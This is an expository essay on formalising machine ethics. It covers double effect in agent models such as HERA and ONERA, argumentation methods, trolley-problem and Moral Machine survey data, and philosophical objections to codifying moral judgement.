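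In their model, leaving the house has a utility of −1 by default and 0 if there is a fire. A utilitarian agent hardly needs this change, because the residents' safety is worth 50, but an agent that follows HERA's version of double effect does. If leaving still counted as −1 during a fire, HERA would forbid the evacuation, because the residents are safe only if they leave, and a bad consequence would therefore be the means to a good one. When leaving counts as 0, HERA permits the evacuation.

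*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) argues that eliciting stakeholders' values is not enough to guarantee that a machine ethics system is correct. The fire example shows one way accurate values can lead to a disastrous verdict. A householder could truthfully say that she dislikes leaving the house and that safety matters fifty times as much to her, and the home would still refuse to evacuate her.

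Dennis and colleagues therefore also checked the agent's behaviour with a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of contexts. They proved that both a utilitarian agent and a Kantian one eventually try to evacuate the house whenever they believe there is a fire. If a resident changed the settings and broke this rule, the checker could show her a situation in which it failed. However, the proof covers only what the agent believes. JUNO treats anything it doesn't believe as false, so an agent with a broken smoke detector would satisfy the rule even if it never tried to evacuate a burning house.

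Context can also change the purpose of an act. In another example, the home can quiet noisy children by turning on a games console. The Kantian agent, which must not use people merely as means, refuses if the parent wants to watch television but agrees if the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents. The children play the same game and are equally quiet in both cases, but only the presents benefit them. The researchers assume that a parent's evening of television does nothing for the children, but admit that this is disputable.

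### Several moral codes at once

Guizol and Baddoura (2018), in *CEMAA*, distinguish two meanings of "context". The *factual context* contains facts that affect a judgement, such as whether somebody is a child or a doctor's patient. The *ethical context* contains the moral codes that apply to the agent, which they call doctrines and which can be legal, social, philosophical or personal. Denouncing somebody in 1945 differs from denouncing a criminal today in both respects, because the person's likely fate and the laws are different.

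Guizol and Baddoura separate the description of a case from the doctrines, so a program can judge the same case under several doctrines. Their main example is the switch case, with a bystander called Pierre.

| Doctrine | Rule | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Do not act in a way that results in a death | Do nothing |
| Personal | Maximise survival | Throw the switch |
| Philosophical, after Socrates | Put the law of the city first | Do nothing |

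The article notes elsewhere that the law forbids leaving people in mortal danger without help. If the table used this as its legal rule, two of the three answers would change, and both the law and the Socratic doctrine would favour throwing the switch.

Each doctrine can also specify which type of doctrine should prevail in a conflict. The Socratic doctrine gives priority to the law, while a warrior's code in another example gives priority to itself. An agent that accepted both would need another rule to choose between them. Guizol and Baddoura had not yet implemented the model, so they had not tested how often such conflicts would arise.

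In this model, double effect is one component of a doctrine, a rule for settling conflicts between simpler rules such as "killing is wrong". To apply it, the program must first check whether the description includes the agent's intentions and whether the act is good, bad or neutral. The article gives two versions of the rule. In a footnote, the bad effect may be as great as the good one, but in the formal example, the good effect must be greater. The two versions lead to opposite verdicts on killing one person to save one other, so two programmers using the article could build robots that behave differently.

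### Ranking values

When two considerations conflict, a program needs priorities to choose between them. In value-based argumentation, which Trevor Bench-Capon introduced in 2002, each argument promotes a value, and an *audience* is somebody who ranks the values. One argument's attack on another succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher than the attacker's.

The drone dilemma can serve as a small example:

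- **A:** Continue the mission, because it protects the factory. (Value: security.)
- **B:** Shield the civilians, because it keeps them safe. (Value: life.)

A and B attack each other because the drone can't do both. If an audience ranks life above security, only B's attack succeeds, so the audience accepts B. An audience with the opposite ranking accepts A.

Now suppose somebody adds a third argument:

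- **C:** The factory is outside the launcher's range. (A factual claim.)

C attacks A. Bench-Capon has every audience rank facts above all other values, so this attack always succeeds. Once A is defeated, B has no undefeated attackers.

| Audience | Accepts with A and B only | Accepts after C is added |
|---|---|---|
| Life above security | B | B and C |
| Security above life | A | B and C |

Bench-Capon calls an argument *subjectively acceptable* if at least one audience accepts it and *objectively acceptable* if every audience does. B is only subjectively acceptable at first, and C makes it objectively acceptable. The method can therefore show that, in a particular case, people don't need to agree on their priorities. If they do need to agree, it shows which two values they have to rank. But like the ONERA ranking of fields, it doesn't account for magnitude, so an audience that puts life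 first would accept an argument based on a tiny risk to life over any argument based on security.

### Weighing facts

In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) give weights to facts but not to principles. They apply the method to a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. The principle of beneficence supports giving it to her, and autonomy supports leaving her alone. They assign a weight of 7 to the risk to her health and 9 to the strength of her refusal.

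The program gives each conclusion the weight of its weakest premise. The principles have infinite weight, so the facts alone determine the result.

| Conclusion | Weights of the facts and steps behind it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Give the medicine | Risk 7 | 7 |
| Do not give the medicine | Refusal 9 | 9 |
| Autonomy is violated | Giving 7, refusal 9 | 7 |
| Beneficence is violated | Not giving 9, risk 7 | 7 |

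Normally, the program finds two solutions, each keeping one principle and giving up the other. The user can also set an *inconsistency budget*, which lets the program ignore conflicts up to a chosen weight. With a budget of 7, it can keep both principles, but it concludes that the robot should both give the medicine and not give it. To choose between these actions, Baldi and colleagues compare their weights. Not giving the medicine has a weight of 9 and giving it has a weight of 7, so the program slightly favours respecting the refusal. A human operator can overrule it.

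Each violation has the lower of the weights for risk and refusal, so the two are always equal and do not affect the choice. The recommendation depends only on whether risk or refusal has the higher weight. If the risk had a weight of 10, the program would favour giving the medicine.

Baldi and colleagues deliberately avoid ranking the principles in advance. However, comparing the two facts directly amounts to giving the principles equal priority, and it assumes that danger and reluctance are measured on the same scale. If a hospital rated refusals from 0 to 5 but kept the ten-point scale for risk, the same refusal would score 4.5 and the recommendation would reverse.

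A doctor would probably use one fact in the example differently. The patient's reduced mental capacity raises the estimated risk but doesn't change the weight of her refusal, which should presumably depend on whether she understands what she is refusing. Guizol and Baddoura describe an earlier medical model by Matthijs Pontier and Johan Hoorn that counts autonomy twice as much as avoiding harm or doing good, on the grounds that patients who are fully aware of the situation should decide for themselves. If Baldi and colleagues' program doubled the weight of autonomy, this patient's refusal would count as 18, and no risk on a ten-point scale could outweigh it.

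Both methods can represent one person's priorities, but machines often serve several people. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) gives the example of a smart home that decides when to turn on the heating for residents with different preferences. Woodgate and Ajmeri argue that researchers should look beyond a single agent's decision to how the whole system is governed, and use several ethical principles to find an outcome fair to everyone. Double effect could rule out some ways of resolving such a conflict, but it doesn't specify whose values define the harms and goods.

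### What people judge acceptable

One possible answer is to use the public's judgements. Psychologists have collected many, and the trolley cases make it possible to compare them with double effect.

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, presented trolley cases to several thousand website visitors. One was the usual loop case, where hitting the man is a means of saving the five. In another version, a heavy object on the loop stops the trolley, and a man standing in front of the object dies as a side effect.

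In *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) later put the switch, loop and footbridge cases to a much larger international sample.

| Case | Approval in Hauser and colleagues | Approval in the 42-country study |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 81% |
| Loop, object stops the trolley | 72% | Not included |
| Loop, man stops the trolley | 56% | 72% |
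| Footbridge | 12% | 51% |

In the first study, approval was 16 percentage points lower when the man was a means than when his death was a side effect, which is consistent with double effect. A majority still permitted the diversion that used him as a means. Most participants also failed to give a reason that could explain why they judged two cases differently. Hauser and colleagues concluded that people may follow something like double effect without being aware of it.

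In the second study, the order was the same in every country, with the switch case the most acceptable and the footbridge case the least, but the levels of approval varied considerably. A program that followed majority opinion would have to forbid pushing the man if it used the figures in one column, but could permit it by a narrow margin if it used those in the other.

Double effect also doesn't explain why approval is so much lower for the footbridge than for the loop, since both use a man as a means. One possible reason is personal force, meaning that the agent harms the victim with his own muscles. *Situational Factors Shape Moral Judgements in the Trolley Dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in 45 countries, which found that personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable in Western, Eastern and Southern countries alike. In Western countries, personal force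 also interacted with whether the harm was intended, but the evidence elsewhere was inconclusive. Guizol and Baddoura class personal force among the hidden factors that influence moral judgements without being moral considerations themselves. If they are right, a program that learned from these judgements would learn to give moral weight to personal force, which few people would defend.

People may also expect different things of a robot than of a person. *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) described a runaway train carrying four miners. Either a repairman or a repair robot could direct it onto a side track, where it would kill one miner. Across two online experiments with 316 participants, people more strongly expected the robot than the repairman to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more for doing nothing. In a 2016 follow-up, this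 difference appeared when a picture showed a mechanical-looking robot but not when it showed a humanoid one.

Judgements about people therefore can't simply be reused to decide what is socially acceptable for a robot. Somebody applying these results to the ONERA model might rate inaction as neutral for a person or a humanoid robot but bad for a machine on wheels. Double effect gives no reason for that difference, because none of its conditions concerns the agent's appearance.

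### The Moral Machine and its public

The largest collection of such judgements comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one.

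The preference for sparing the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, so a car that followed local opinion might have to change its priorities when it crossed a border. But Guizol and Baddoura cite separate experiments in which Japanese participants also found it more acceptable to sacrifice the old than the young. They found this surprising because of the respect for elders in Japan.

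These numbers are less informative about public opinion than their size suggests. The visitors chose to take part, and many were university-educated young men. Bonnemains and colleagues also object that the site sorts people into categories such as young or old, athletic or obese, and law-abiding or not, and so leads visitors to base their choices on those categories. A visitor who thinks a car should ignore age can't choose that answer.

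Studies so far suggest that developers cannot reliably save money by using language models instead of surveys to estimate public opinion. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) put dilemmas based on the Moral Machine to 19 models in more than 100 languages, and found that how well the models matched human preferences varied considerably between languages. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models favoured inaction more strongly than people did and could change their advice when the question was reworded. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to survey people to find out.

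### Turning opinions into rules

Surveys produce answers about particular cases, while a formal model needs general rules or rankings. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) propose a way to get from one to the other in *An Approach for Combining Ethical Principles with Public Opinion to Guide Public Policy*. As Baldi and colleagues summarise it, the method has three steps:

1. Write short cases that represent conflicts between abstract values.
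2. Ask the public what should happen in each.
3. Use inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules, to find principles that account for the answers.

Suppose most people would spare two pedestrians rather than one, and five rather than two, but would spare one who is crossing legally rather than two who are not. The program might propose the rule "spare the larger group unless only the larger group is breaking the law". Somebody could notice that this rule would sacrifice fifty jaywalkers to save one pedestrian crossing legally, and either reject the rule or ask the public about that case. People can read and criticise such a rule more easily than millions of separate answers.

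However, the public's answers may not fit any consistent ranking. Suppose three groups of equal size rank privacy, safety and autonomy as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Privacy | Safety | Autonomy |
| 2 | Safety | Autonomy | Privacy |
| 3 | Autonomy | Privacy | Safety |

Two of the groups prefer privacy to safety, two prefer safety to autonomy, and two prefer autonomy to privacy. Each group's own preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a circle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. The ONERA model requires preference to be transitive, so from the first two results the program would infer that privacy is preferable to autonomy, which contradicts the third. Someone has to decide how to break the circle, because the survey results don't settle it.

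Researchers who build these systems also have to decide whose views to seek. In their ethics statement, Dennis and colleagues ask which stakeholders a project consults, whom it leaves out, and when society's values should override an individual user's. They offer their software as one tool for answering such questions, within a much wider discussion that includes philosophy and social science.

### The case against codifying moral judgement

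Even a perfect survey would show only what people accept. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving decided in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between potential victims by age, sex or other personal features. A majority that wants to spare the young disagrees with that rule, but majorities can be wrong about morality, and the size of this one doesn't refute the commission's reasons.

A defender of surveys could answer that legitimacy is separate from truth. A robot that acts in public imposes its priorities on the people nearby, who may be entitled to a say even if they are sometimes wrong. This is a good argument for consulting the public where reasonable people differ. It is weaker when the majority wants to impose a risk on a minority, because the people who bear the harm are outvoted.

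Some philosophers have a more basic objection, which applies to expert rules as much as to popular ones. John McDowell argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that nobody can write down a good person's moral outlook as a set of rules. However carefully someone drafts the rules, applying them mechanically will seem wrong to him in some cases, even though he has not changed his mind. On this view, good people see what matters in a situation without applying a formula they could state.

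Jonathan Dancy reaches a similar conclusion in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). He argues that moral thought doesn't depend on general principles, because a feature that counts in favour of something in one case may count against it in another. He calls this the holism of reasons. Normally, if an object looks red to me, that is a reason to believe it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the object is blue. Likewise, the pleasure an act gives people usually counts in its favour, but a crowd's enjoyment of a public execution makes the execution worse.

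If he is right, assigning a permanent value to each fact is a mistake. HERA's utilities and the ONERA functions have this weakness unless somebody changes the entries from case to case. Dennis and colleagues' guard formulas partly address it by letting a feature's value change with the context. John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) shows that variation between cases is compatible with principles, because ordinary rules with exceptions can represent the example of the drug. One rule supports believing that something is red if it looks red, and another cancels the first if the person has taken the drug.

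Dancy can reply that the list of exceptions may never end. The smart home needed an exception for people who were awake at night, and would need others for people who are awake with a migraine or have got up to look at the stars. Horty's logic can represent each exception once somebody thinks of it, but can't show that the list is complete. Neither argument proves that a complete list is impossible, though the history of double effect gives little reason to expect one. The Salmanticenses already doubted that they could make their rules on proportion more specific.

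McDowell's good person doesn't need a complete list of priorities because she can rely on sound judgement. A robot without explicit priorities still acts on implicit ones, such as a default its programmers never discussed or a pattern in its training data. The people affected can inspect a priority and demand that somebody change it only if it has been written down, as with the claim that harm to civilians is proportional to the safety of a factory. This is a strong argument for making priorities explicit, but it doesn't show that the explicit ones are correct or complete. An explicit list may also lead people to argue about its numbers and overlook what it omits, such as whether the man on the footbridge agreed to be pushed.

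### Locating subjectivity

Bonnemains and colleagues accept that the inputs to their approach are subjective, but say that formalising a judgement enables people to identify and locate the subjectivity "more precisely". They list several places where it can arise, including the choice and calibration of sensors, the selection of facts, the sorting of facts into positive and negative, the nature of each decision, the rankings and the aggregation criterion.

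The claim holds up well for rankings, as the operator's objections to the drone's verdict illustrate. But an omitted fact has no entry to question, so someone has to notice the omission without the formula's help.

The list also omits the causal links, such as the one from the drone's destruction to the civilians' safety. That link alone makes shielding the civilians unacceptable, but it looks like a description of physics, so an operator looking for value judgements would probably miss it. Formalisation therefore identifies the subjective inputs that modellers recognise as subjective, but it can hide others among the facts.

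With the each-for-one criterion, the formula alone never determines the verdict on a single case, because a modeller can get either verdict on any decision. The modeller can forbid the decision by rating it as bad, or permit it by rating it as neutral and classing none of its effects as negative. If there are no harms, the requirements that no harm be a means and that every harm be proportional to some good are automatically met.

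Having to use the same inputs in several cases constrains a modeller. Suppose somebody wants the robot to push the man off the footbridge, and so rates the push as neutral and stops counting his death as negative. If all lives are equal, the death of the person on the side track is no longer negative either, nor are the deaths of the five. The robot is then permitted to push the man, but also to stand by and let the trolley hit the five. The modeller can avoid this only by giving some reason why the man's death differs from theirs, and a moral argument about the case ought to begin with that reason.

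A principle can have a definite structure and still leave its users to supply the judgements that go into it, so the formula's openness doesn't rule it out as the philosophers' principle. Mangan's four conditions, for example, don't specify which acts are bad in themselves or which reasons are proportionately grave.

The ONERA model and Mangan's conditions use "good" and "bad" differently. Mangan's conditions refer to what is actually good or bad, which people can be mistaken about, while the ONERA model refers to what the agent values or what society accepts. If a warrior sincerely considers it honourable to kill a rival, the decision would be good according to the model, but Mangan would say that the warrior was wrong about the act. The same formula can be used with either meaning. If the inputs are claims about what is really good and bad, it applies the philosophers' principle, and those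 claims need moral arguments to support them. If the inputs are opinion poll results, it calculates what double effect would permit if the public were right.
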